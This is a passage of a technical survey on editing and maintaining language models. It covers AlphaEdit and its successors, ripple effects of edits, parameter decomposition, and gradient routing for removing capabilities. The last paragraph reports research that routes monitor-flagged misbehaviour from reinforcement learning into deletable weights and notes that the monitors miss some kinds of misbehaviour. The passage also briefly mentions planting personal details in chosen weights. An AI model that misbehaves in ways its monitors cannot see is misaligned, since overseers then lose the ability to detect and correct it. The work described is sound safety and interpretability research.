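AlphaEdit then looks for the best change of this form. With K₁ and V₁ for the new keys and their target outputs, and K_p for the keys of earlier edits, it minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects earlier edits. With R = V₁ − WK₁ for the missing outputs, the solution is

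ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

For one new key k\*, and without the second and third terms as penalties, the smallest change that fits the new fact exactly is simpler:

ΔP = r (Pk\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀPk\*)

Suppose the layer has three dimensions and the preserved keys are the three vectors at 120 degrees in the plane of the first two coordinates. P then keeps only the third coordinate. If the new key is (0.8, 0, 0.6), the formula gives Pk\* = (0, 0, 0.6), k\*ᵀPk\* = 0.36 and a change of r (0, 0, 1.67). The output for the new key changes by 0.6 × 1.67 r, which is r up to rounding, and the preserved outputs don't change.

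If the new key's third coordinate is only 0.1, the change has to be r (0, 0, 10). The preserved keys are still safe, but a fact outside K₀ whose key has a third coordinate of 0.2 would shift by 2r. Strictly protecting some facts can therefore increase the damage to others. AlphaEdit's penalty on ‖ΔP‖² limits such large changes by letting the new fact fall short of its target.

In the original tests, AlphaEdit outperformed the older editors. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, its success rate was 98.9% and its specificity 67.9%, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. AlphaEdit's scores on six tests of general language ability held up through 3,000 edits, while the older methods' scores approached zero by 2,000. But the unedited model's specificity was 89.5%, so AlphaEdit still lost more than 20 points on the measure of what its projection is meant to protect.

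### When the unused directions run out

If the new key lies in the plane of the preserved keys, Pk\* is zero and AlphaEdit can't make the edit. This happens in the two-dimensional example because k₂ and k₃ span the whole plane, so protecting both leaves no direction in which to edit k₁.

Language models are close to this situation. AlphaEdit estimates K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the number of entries in each key (6,400 in GPT-2 XL and 14,336 in Llama 3 8B). Liu, Liu and Li note that K₀K₀ᵀ then typically has full rank, so the keys use every direction to some extent and the exact null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit gets around this by treating eigenvalues below 0.01 as zero.

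The cut-off lets the editor work but makes the guarantee approximate. A change of size s along a direction with eigenvalue λ shifts the preserved outputs by a total squared amount of s²λ. With λ = 0.01 and s = 1, this is a negligible 0.01. A thousand such changes add up to about 10 if their output directions are random, and 10,000 if they all point the same way. Liu, Liu and Li measured this leakage over 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B and found that AlphaEdit's kept growing and often exceeded that of MEMIT, which offers no guarantee. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the estimate also depends on which facts are in the sample.

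Each edit also leaves fewer free directions for later ones. If m directions are free at the start, at most m edits with independent keys can fit exactly without changing any earlier ones.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original editing scores at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000, still in batches of 100. At 5,000 edits, success had fallen to 48–49%, roughly chance, in all four models they tested. At 10,000, it remained at that level in two models but had risen to 69% in Llama 3 8B and 98% in GPT-J. Damaged weights can't easily explain GPT-J's near-complete recovery, so the drop at 5,000 may partly be due to a fault in the test, which Suresh and Hariharan don't rule out. The Llama 3 figure at 10,000 is more credible because Wang, Lyu and colleagues independently measured 67%.

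Suresh and Hariharan found that Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general ability, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of whether it refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, although none of them concerned safety. The edited models wrote incoherent text after only 2,000 edits, but the researchers could not tell whether the edits or the published code caused this.

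The projection also depends on a particular architecture. On Gemma 2 2B, AlphaEdit succeeded on only 45% of CounterFact edits. Suresh and Hariharan trace this to an extra rescaling step after Gemma's MLP layers, which means a change to the matrix no longer adds a predictable vector to the running sum. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but on Qwen2.5 3B it had a 99.8% success rate and lost four points in specificity.

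### Successors to AlphaEdit

Several newer editors keep the projection and fix its weaknesses. *EvoEdit* (2025) re-estimates the null space as edits accumulate. BetaEdit (Liu, Liu and Li) does this every 1,000 edits and also restores the objective's penalty for disturbing preserved outputs, because the projection doesn't fully prevent such disturbance. On Llama 3 8B, removing either the re-estimation or the penalty reduced success after 5,000 CounterFact edits to zero.

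Wang, Lyu and colleagues drop the strict projection. Their editor, RLSEdit, chooses the matrix W that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖WKᵢ − Vᵢ‖² + λ²‖W − W₀‖² + μ²‖WK₀ − V₀‖²

where the sum runs over all edits so far and W₀ is the original matrix. Every goal can give way a little, so the editor never runs out of allowed directions. A recursive formula updates the solution after each batch without going back through the earlier ones.

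NMKE, a method from Liu, Sun and colleagues, starts from AlphaEdit's calculation but applies the change only to selected neurons. Some of these matter for all the prompts in a batch, and others matter strongly for one of them. Leaving the remaining neurons unchanged seems to be important. A variant that scaled each neuron's update by its importance, without excluding any, had a specificity of 19% after 2,000 ZsRE edits, compared with 74% for the full method.

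The table gives results, in percent, for CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. The three papers score their tests differently, so only results from the same paper can be compared fairly.

| Test | Editor | Success | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 edits, one at a time (Liu, Sun and colleagues) | AlphaEdit | 22 | 4 |
| | NMKE | 98 | 38 |
| 10,000 edits, one at a time (Liu, Liu and Li) | AlphaEdit | 0 | 0 |
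| | BetaEdit | 73 | 10 |
| 10,000 edits, batches of 100 (Wang, Lyu and colleagues) | AlphaEdit | 67 | 52 |
| | RLSEdit | 90 | 61 |

BetaEdit's specificity of 10% is about half that of the unedited model, which scored only 22% on this test because it requires the true answer to be the top prediction. After 1,000 edits, when AlphaEdit was still working, NMKE's narrower updates carried over to paraphrases less well than AlphaEdit's (65% against 76%). On Qwen2.5 7B, RLSEdit and AlphaEdit were about equally good after 10,000 edits, so the gap between them in the table depends partly on the model.

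Early edits are still the most likely to fail. After 10,000 edits with RLSEdit, the success rate was 81% for the first 4,000 and 71% for the first 500. *HiEdit*, which uses reinforcement learning, reports strong results after 20,000 ZsRE edits, the longest sequence in any of these studies. A maintainer could make thousands of corrections before the model becomes unusable, but none of these editors leaves everything else unchanged.

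### Consequences that should change

An edit that changed only one fact would leave related facts out of date. Suppose Maria Rossi leaves Acme, in Lyon, for a job at Birk, in Turin, and an engineer changes the model's completion of "Maria Rossi works for" from "Acme" to "Birk". If the edit affects nothing else, the model will still give Lyon as the city where she works. The edit should also change that city, her manager and her commute, but not her birthplace or the city where her former colleagues work.

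*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark for measuring such effects. For each of about 5,000 edits, it tests facts that follow from the new one and facts that should stay the same. In Maria's case, the questions might ask for her employer's city, refer to her by a nickname, or ask where she was born. The editing methods tested, including ROME and MEMIT, failed to produce consistent changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, gave the best scores.

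*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models on questions that combine several facts, such as "In which city is Maria Rossi's employer based?" Edited versions of GPT-J recalled more than 90% of the facts that ROME or MEMIT had inserted, but answered fewer than 10% of the questions that depended on them. The unedited model had answered over 40% of the corresponding questions about the original facts, so its difficulty combining facts explains only part of the failure.

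A likely reason is that a transformer runs its layers in a fixed order. To answer the question about Maria's employer, the model has to retrieve "Birk" and then look up where Birk is. If "Birk" appears in the running vector only after layer 20, and layer 10 holds Birk's location, the model has already passed the layer it needs. A fact stated in the prompt is available from the first layer, which may be why the prompt-based method did better.

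Models can also store a fact separately from the fact that implies it. Training texts may have stated both that Maria works for Acme and that she works in Lyon, and if the model can fit both statements, gradient descent doesn't require it to derive one from the other. Database designers avoid this duplication by recording the employer once and looking up the city through it, so that one correction updates both. In a trained network, an engineer usually can't tell which answers the model derives and which it has stored as separate facts.

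### Whether a fact can be maintained alone

Listing the consequences is harder than it seems, because most of them are only probable. Suppose 80% of Birk's employees work in Turin and 20% in a branch in Lyon. Someone who learns only that Maria has joined Birk should give Turin a probability of 0.8. But suppose the model also contains the information that she has kept her flat in Lyon, and that 10% of people in her position would do so if they worked in Turin, compared with 90% if they worked in Lyon. By Bayes' rule, the probability of Turin is then

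(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

After the same edit, "Turin" should be a more likely answer than "Lyon" if the model lacks the information about the flat, and less likely if the model has it. The correct side effects depend on what other information the model contains, so no benchmark can provide a single list of them that is correct for every model.

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Fundamental Problems with Model Editing*. They treat editing as belief revision, the old philosophical problem of how a rational person should change their other beliefs after learning something new. The paper describes twelve unsolved difficulties. One is that nobody has a general way to work out an edit's distant consequences. Another is that a language model may not have a single set of beliefs to revise, because it learned to imitate many writers who disagree.

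Because there were no correct answers to compare edits against, researchers generated training text from the Wikidata database in which some properties of a person depend statistically on others. They trained a small language model on this text and calculated what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from the same data. Edits could change the requested fact, but the model's probabilities for dependent facts did not change as the ideal reasoner's did. The artificial text makes this a clean test of coherence, though a large model trained on ordinary language might do better.

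These results complicate the idea of exclusivity. An edit should leave unrelated facts alone, but a specificity test that counts every other change as damage would also penalize correct consequences, such as Maria's workplace moving to Turin. An engineer needs unrelated answers to be independent of the edited parameters and the fact's consequences to depend on them. Storing a fact in its own parameters can keep unrelated answers independent, but the consequences will change with the fact only if the rest of the network uses those parameters whenever it answers a related question.

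How much changing a fact disturbs others depends on the fact. Hardly anything follows from a phone number, so an engineer could maintain it separately from other facts. After changing someone's employer, the engineer also has to find and correct any answers that depend on the employer but are stored separately, or else use a model that works them out from the employer each time.

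## Decomposing a trained network's weights into separable components

Some researchers ask whether a trained network already consists of separable parts that an engineer could list, label and change one at a time. They start from the weights, whereas model editors start from a fact and look for weights to change. Neurons and layers are poor candidates for these parts because each serves many functions, but the network might still be separable in some other way.

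### Clusters of neurons

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak connections to the rest. They treated the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection and scored each division by its normalized cut:

n-cut = Σᵢ (strength of connections leaving group i) / (strength of all connections at group i's neurons)

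Suppose two groups each have internal connections with a total strength of 9, and the connections between them have a total strength of 2. Each internal connection counts twice, once at each end, so each group's total is 2 × 9 + 2 = 20 and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. A lower n-cut means the groups are more separate. Trained networks usually had lower n-cuts than untrained ones, and often lower than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Filan and colleagues also trained small networks to be more clusterable with little loss of accuracy.

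This score doesn't measure what a cluster does. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability*, added a penalty on connections between clusters during training and then examined the clusters' functions. They report that the models learned different, disjoint and smaller circuits (the parts of a network that a behaviour uses). This doesn't help with a network already trained without the penalty. Superposition also limits how well any division of such a network's neurons can work, because if every neuron takes part in many features, any boundary between neurons also splits features.

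### A matrix as a sum of components

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing a network into units that do not depend on neurons. They write the network's parameters as a sum of components, chosen so that each component is as simple as possible and the network uses as few of them as possible on each input. In their first method, every component was as large as the whole network, and the researcher had to guess in advance how many components the network would use on an input.

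Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made this cheaper by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each piece measures how strongly the layer's input points along V and adds that multiple of U to the output. A ROME edit has the same form but adds a new piece, while decomposition looks for pieces already in the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues call these pieces subcomponents and reserve "component" for groups that work together, but this section uses "component" for both. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, so it can have one for each of many overlapping features.

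Infinitely many sums give the same matrix. To choose among them, the method asks which components each input needs, and tests this by ablation. For an input x, a small auxiliary network gives every component a causal importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the component by a random number, its mask:

m = g + (1 − g) r

where r is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 stays at full strength. One with g = 0 can end up at any strength from zero to full, and one with g = 0.95 loses at most 5%. If the network's output stays the same whatever the random numbers are, the components with low importance really were unnecessary for that input.

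The full objective has four terms:

L = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_recon + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ Σ |g|ᵖ

The first term is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components. L_recon measures how far the masked network's output is from the original output, and L_layerwise measures the same difference with only one layer masked at a time. The last term sums the importances of all components, each raised to a power p. Without it, the auxiliary network could set every g to 1 and avoid ablating anything. The β's set the balance between the terms.

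### A toy case

The network with three features in two dimensions shows what this objective prefers. Its first matrix has one column per feature and one row per neuron:

W = [1 −0.5 −0.5; 0 0.87 −0.87]

As before, the network reads the features back with dot products and sets negative results to zero.

One possible decomposition has a component for each row, and so for each neuron. If only feature 2 is active, the intact network gives it the value 1. Removing the first row lowers that value to 0.75. Removing the second row instead gives features 2 and 3 the same value, 0.25. So features 2 and 3 each need both components, while feature 1 needs only the first. If the three features are equally common, an input needs 1.67 components on average.

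The other decomposition has a component for each column. Feature 2 then uses only the second column, because the other two columns get multiplied by zero. Every input needs exactly one component, so this version scores better on the objective. It is also better for maintenance, since deleting the first column removes only feature 1, whereas deleting the first row damages all three features.

The random masks matter when a layer has no such separable parts. Suppose the network multiplies its two-dimensional vector by an identity matrix I, which leaves it unchanged, before reading the features. An accurate decomposition of I has two components, and both are necessary for every input. A misleading one uses k₁k₁ᵀ, k₂k₂ᵀ and k₃k₃ᵀ, where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the columns of W. These add up to 1.5 I, so the decomposition also includes a fourth component, −0.5 I, which is supposedly unnecessary for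 every input. When feature 1 is active, k₁k₁ᵀ alone gives the right output, so one component seems to be enough instead of two. But the masks also switch on the other three components at random strengths, and the value for feature 1 then varies between 0.5 and 1.5. The reconstruction loss therefore rules out the misleading decomposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method on a network like this with five features in two dimensions, allowing up to 20 components per matrix. It found five components in the first matrix, one per column, and two in the identity matrix. In another toy network, 50 neurons computed 100 simple functions, one for each input. The method split the layer's input matrix into 100 components, one per function, with each component connected to many neurons. This is the clearest evidence that a network can have separable parts that examining its neurons would not reveal.

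The method also worked when the functions were spread over two or three layers, but the results then depended on the random starting point. Bushnaq and colleagues knew in advance which pieces belonged together in these networks. For a real model, someone would have to work out the grouping.

### A small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) decomposed a whole language model, a tiny one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its version of the method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), also searches for the masks that damage the output most, so it tests more strictly whether a component is needed. VPD found about 10,000 active components, and an average token needed 205 of them.

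Many of these components had recognizable roles. One pair in the second attention layer makes tokens attend to the tokens just before them. The pair works across several heads, whereas earlier research usually attributed this behaviour to a single head. Removing the pair's query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query components in that layer had little effect.

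To test editing, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face. They picked one component that responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced its U with a vector that favours the letter "o". This worked without any training, but a low-rank adapter trained on 947 examples did better, with fewer side effects than this edit both near emoticons and in other text. An adapter trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit near emoticons but more elsewhere. The task also favoured the edit, because the researchers chose it after the model seemed to have a few components used only for emoticons.

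Components can also guide fine-tuning. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon case study on the same model, reports improved results from training only the one component whose description mentioned German exclusively. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is consistent with the idea that a component's label can help an engineer choose what to train.

### Decomposing only what chosen inputs use

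A maintainer who wants to change one skill does not need a map of the whole network. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the parts that a chosen set of target texts uses. Everything else goes into one catch-all component per matrix:

W′ = Σ m_c U_cV_cᵀ + m_Δ (W − Σ U_cV_cᵀ)

On target text, the training procedure chooses the masks that most degrade the output, including a mask m_Δ that can switch off the catch-all, so the small components have to reproduce the model's output by themselves. On ordinary text, the catch-all stays fully on. The penalty on importance applies to both kinds of text, which discourages components that are also needed for ordinary text.

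The ordinary text is essential because a decomposition trained only on target text reproduced the model's answers on that text, but its components were arbitrary in directions that the target text never used. Deleting any component disrupted the model's predictions on other text.

Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted just two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", whose endings had been memorized by a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters. The decomposition produced 248 components, some used for only one of the two lines. Deleting the components specific to a line removed its ending and left predictions on other text almost unchanged. Vigouroux and Sharkey also swapped the U vectors within two pairs of components, scaling them to match. The model then completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", but still predicted both normally in unrelated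 contexts. The swap is stronger evidence than the deletion because the training objective does not reward components for being swappable.

Their broader target was CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They used the four-layer model from the VPD study, and the decomposition took about 7% of the computation needed to decompose the full model. A network made of only the 1,638 resulting components predicted CSS much as the original did (a KL divergence of about 0.6). On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2, and on English text the network mostly produced "the".

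Deleting all 1,638 components extracted for CSS would damage much more than the model's CSS skill, because many of them also help with other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore looked for components that were often active on CSS and rarely on other text. One such component responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Subtracting these components one at a time made the model worse at CSS and did not change its performance on other languages.

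### Deleting components in larger models

In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and checked whether deleting components had selective effects. Their results give reason to doubt the claim, made in the LessWrong announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that parameter decomposition is "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale".

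To define the effects, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a layer's output as a few active features out of tens of thousands. For a target feature, they estimated which components influenced it most, subtracted between one and 50 of these from the weight matrix, and computed

selectivity = change in target feature / (change in target feature + change in all other features)

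They then divided the result by the selectivity of deleting the same number of random components. A ratio of 1 means deleting the chosen components was no more selective than deleting random ones. The table gives this ratio for edits to single features, with the selectivity itself in brackets.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.9 (1.7%) | 0.5 (0.4%) | 0.9 (2.0%) |
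| ASPD | 3.1 (4.0%) | 2.7 (1.3%) | 6.7 (5.3%) |
| PD Transcoder | 3.0 (4.9%) | 4.3 (1.2%) | 2.5 (5.0%) |

VPD did no better than random deletion in any of the models. ASPD and PD Transcoder, both from Cao and colleagues, did better. These two methods train components to reproduce the output of the matrix itself, rather than judging them by the model's final answer. ASPD also ties each component to one feature of the model's activations.

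The ratios make ASPD look better than it is. On Qwen3 8B, its selectivity was less than three times VPD's, and the gap in the ratios is wider because random deletions were less selective for ASPD than for VPD. Even in ASPD's best result, about 95% of the total change was in features that nobody meant to edit. Some of these may be closely related to the target, and the change is spread over many features, but the edits are still far from exclusive to the target. The test may also favour ASPD, because ASPD learns features in much the same way as the autoencoder used for scoring. Cao and colleagues ran VPD themselves, so its developers might get better results from it.

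ASPD has a different problem as a maintenance tool: it doesn't require the components to add up to the original matrix. If a matrix contains a part P but the method finds 2P, subtracting that component leaves −P, so the edit reverses the part instead of removing it. When Cao and colleagues added the requirement to PD Transcoder, edits became less selective in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B and stayed about the same in Qwen3 8B. Nobody has yet shown a decomposition of a large model that both adds up to the original weights and supports selective deletion.

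### Requirements for maintenance

The training objective is based on which components a single input needs, but deleting a component affects every input. Checking exclusivity therefore requires a broad sample of other text, including rare cases, because an average over ordinary text can hide serious damage to a small part of it. Vigouroux and Sharkey partly addressed this by measuring both the typical and the 99th-percentile damage from deleting each component, using over 100,000 tokens.

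Containment is harder to establish because the objective rewards short lists of components. If layers 10 and 20 can each produce the answer "France" on their own, the method can list only layer 10's component as needed. Deleting that component then leaves the answer unchanged because layer 20 still produces it.

Vigouroux and Sharkey reproduced this problem in a toy model they trained to do the same copying task in two attention layers. The decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts. To detect such omissions, they propose deleting a component from the full model and, separately, from a network that has only the listed components. If the deletion does harm only in the smaller network, something outside the list was compensating in the full model. The numpy and pandas components showed no sign of hidden duplicates, but the CSS components showed some. Brief retraining, as in Guo and colleagues'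 study, would be a further check.

A related objection is that the components may not be faithful to what the network does. Six of VPD's components were enough to predict "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.59 in the original model. But when Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey searched for the most damaging strengths for the components left out, the probability fell below 0.0005. With a larger set of 150 components, it stayed at 0.44 under the same kind of search. Small sets can therefore give the right answer while leaving out much of the computation behind it. The complete decomposition also failed under a long enough search, with its KL divergence from the original model rising from 0.8 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey argue that perfect resistance to such searches would not be desirable, which leaves open how much resistance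 is enough.

Decompositions are also not unique. Two full decompositions of the four-layer model from different random starting points had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5 between their best-matching vectors, where 1 means identical directions. Some of this variation is harmless, since many different pairs of components add up to the same identity matrix. The choice of target text also affects how finely the method divides the network. On the numpy and pandas phrases, targeted decomposition of the same model found 77 components, while those phrases activated 1,708 components of the full decomposition. For maintenance, deleting "the numpy components" should have the same effect whichever run produced them, even if the lists of components differ. Comparing the edited models' outputs would test this.

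The method also has difficulty with components that every token needs, because it separates mechanisms by when the model uses them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a commenter concedes that the method would struggle to tell apart many circuits in one layer that are all active on every token.

The most immediate obstacle to decomposing large models is the compute required. To apply VPD to all of GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues followed the original design and trained an auxiliary network with roughly 400 million parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-2 small. Targeted decomposition takes less compute, but Vigouroux and Sharkey have not tried it on anything larger than their 12-layer model. A low-rank adapter takes much less compute, so decomposition would have to offer something that an adapter can't, such as removing a function instead of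 overriding it.

Even a perfect decomposition would only reveal how training arranged the network. If the model uses one mechanism for indentation in both CSS and Python, the correct decomposition will show a single shared component, and deleting it will impair the model's performance in both languages.

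## Training a capability into chosen parameters

The alternative is to decide where a capability will go before the model learns it. If only a reserved group of weights may learn from texts about biology, an engineer who later wants to remove the biology doesn't have to search for it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, turned this idea into a training method in which the label of each example decides which parameters may learn from it. (Boglioni and colleagues later used a similar restriction to plant personal details in known weights.)

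### Gradient routing

In its simplest form, gradient routing adds one factor to the ordinary gradient step:

θ ← θ − η m(x) ⊙ ∇L(x)

Here x is a training example, and the mask m(x) has a 1 for every parameter that may learn from x and a 0 for every other parameter. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries.

The definition that Cloud and colleagues give is more general, because it puts the masks inside the calculation of the gradient. That calculation, called backpropagation, starts at the loss and works back through the network, multiplying derivatives along each connection and adding them where paths meet. Gradient routing gives each connection an extra weight α, which can differ from one example to the next:

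∂̃L/∂v = Σ_u α_vu (∂̃L/∂u)(∂u/∂v)

The sum runs over every value u that the network computes directly from v, and the tilde marks a routed derivative. With α = 1 everywhere, this is ordinary backpropagation. Setting an α to 0 blocks the example's gradient through that connection. The weights α apply only in the backward pass, so they don't change the model's prediction.

In code this takes one line per layer. The programmer replaces the layer's output a with

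m a + (1 − m) stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but counts as a constant when the program computes gradients. The sum equals a whatever m is, while its derivative with respect to a is m.

Cloud and colleagues tried the method on several small problems. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they chose one entry of the running vector. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient through all the other entries in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with the chosen entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had masked gradients only for "California". In a grid game, they routed an agent's labelled attempts to reach two kinds of square into separate modules. With labels for 5% of the squares, the module for the wanted kind did about as well as other methods with six times as many labels.

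A test with a 0.7-billion-parameter model isolated the capability less cleanly. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight MLP layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the neurons were far from exclusive to virology. Brief fine-tuning on ordinary text, followed by retraining on two virology texts, reduced the increases to 0.18 on virology texts and 0.03 on web text. The remaining gap suggests that the deletion removed some knowledge of virology, though retraining on two texts is a weak test of whether the model could relearn it.

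### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) introduces a stricter version called Selective Gradient Masking. The engineer first reserves a few MLP neurons and attention heads in every layer. For each neuron, this covers its row of W₁, its entry in b₁ and its column of W₂. For each head, it covers the query, key and value matrices and the head's part of the attention output matrix. θ_F denotes all the reserved weights, and θ_R denotes the rest of the network.

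A classifier then sorts the training texts. Those that clearly belong to the unwanted subject form the forget set, some that clearly don't form the retain set, and everything else stays unlabelled. Training treats the three groups differently:

| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forget | θ_F and θ_R | θ_F only |
| Retain | θ_R, with θ_F set to zero | θ_R only |
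| Unlabelled | θ_F and θ_R | θ_F and θ_R |

After training, the engineer permanently sets θ_F to zero. The rule for forget texts supports containment by keeping what the network learns from them out of θ_R. The rule for retain texts supports exclusivity by training the network in the state it will be in after the deletion. Unlabelled texts get ordinary training because their group is unknown.

Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations, but Shilov and colleagues mask the gradients of parameters. A layer with one input and two neurons shows why this matters. Let the input be 1 and both input weights be 1, so that both neurons have an activation of 1, and let the output weights be 1 and −3. Suppose that neuron 1 is reserved, the example is a forget text, and the loss rises by 1 for each unit of output. The correct gradients are then:

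- 1 and −3 for the two input weights
- 1 and 1 for the two output weights
- 1 − 3 = −2 for the input, which backpropagation passes to earlier layers

Masking the activation gradient of neuron 2 protects its input weight. But the gradient for its output weight is the output's gradient times the activation, 1 × 1, which doesn't depend on the masked gradient, so the forget text still updates that weight. Earlier layers also receive a gradient of 1 instead of −2, so reserved weights there may move in the wrong direction. The path around the layer adds 1 to both values, but they still have opposite signs. Selective Gradient Masking computes all the gradients correctly, then sets the two for neuron 2's weights to zero.

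Shilov and colleagues compared the variants on Wikipedia text, with biology as the subject to remove. The older version's final losses were roughly those of a model trained on filtered text after 20% of its training. Part of the difference may come from layers that the older version left unmasked. Another variant masked parameter gradients but let forget texts update W₂ and the attention output matrices. It kept more general knowledge than the full method but had a worse balance between forgetting and retaining.

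### Removing Spanish from a bilingual model

The most controlled test used simple children's stories in English and their Spanish translations, totalling 1.2 billion tokens. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. A quarter of the English stories formed the retain set, and the rest were unlabelled. To simulate a classifier that misses some Spanish stories, they moved a varying share of those stories into the unlabelled group.

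They compared this with data filtering, which leaves the labelled Spanish stories out of training. With perfect labels, filtering is hard to beat, because the model never sees any Spanish. But a filter that misses 1% of the Spanish stories leaves about 7 million tokens of Spanish in the training data, and the model learns from them normally. Missing even a small share of the stories made the filtered model much better at Spanish, whereas the model with reserved weights improved slowly. With 1% missed, that model's final loss on Spanish was nearly as high as that of a model trained with a perfect filter. It was worse at English, though, with a final loss about equal to what the filtered model had reached 80% of the way through training.

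Before measuring these losses, Shilov and colleagues fitted one adjustable constant for each token in the vocabulary. Without this correction, a model could look ignorant of Spanish just because it gives Spanish words very low probabilities.

The classifier can also mislabel an English story as Spanish. Only the reserved weights then learn from that story, and deleting them removes what they learned. Filtering would also lose the story. Shilov and colleagues varied both kinds of error and found that their method removed more Spanish than filtering whenever the classifier missed some of the Spanish stories, with the clearest advantage when it caught between 40% and 80% of them. However, their method had higher English loss than filtering under most conditions, so a developer with a nearly perfect classifier should probably just filter.

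### Absorption

It is surprising that the method copes with unlabelled Spanish stories, since each one may update every weight in the network. Cloud and colleagues had seen the same effect in a model trained on stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When only some of those stories were labelled, routing and deletion removed more of the capability than retraining without the labelled ones did. They proposed an explanation called absorption, in which labelled examples create useful features in the reserved weights. These features then help to predict similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

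For one token with loss −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the correct token, the gradient with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. If the reserved weights have already learned some Spanish and raise p from 0.01 to 0.9, that gradient shrinks from 0.99 to 0.1, and the rest of the network learns about a tenth as much from an unlabelled Spanish story.

This explanation requires the reserved weights to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues also tested a design called DEMix, in which one MLP ran only on labelled forest stories and another ran on everything else. Deleting the forest MLP made the model worse at forest stories only when every forest story had a label. Otherwise, the other MLP learned to predict forest stories from the unlabelled ones, because the forest MLP was inactive on them.

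Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets through, using a quantity they call leakage:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

The numerator comes from ordinary models trained on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the model with reserved weights was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of about 0.007. A filtered model has a leakage of 1 by definition. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

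That trend is encouraging because the number of reserved neurons and heads per layer stayed the same while the models grew. But the models were all very small and spanned only an eightfold range in size. The leakage figures also lack the correction for absurdly low probabilities, so some of the models' apparent inability to predict Spanish may be superficial, and the true leakage may be higher.

The gradients provide more direct evidence. Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it new stories without masking, and computed the size of the gradient relative to the size of the weights, |∇θ|/|θ|, for each group of weights. Spanish stories mostly updated the reserved weights, and English stories mostly updated the others. The separation was weaker in the unreserved weights, which got updates of similar size from both languages. If only size mattered, more Spanish should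 have leaked into them than did. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the updates matters too, but they did not measure it.

Later work has not settled the mechanism. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters with reinforcement learning and routed flagged misbehaviour into add-on weights. The monitors that flagged it always missed certain kinds of misbehaviour, which is harder to handle and more realistic than labels missing at random. Deleting the add-on weights still removed most of the misbehaviour, including the kinds the monitors could not detect.

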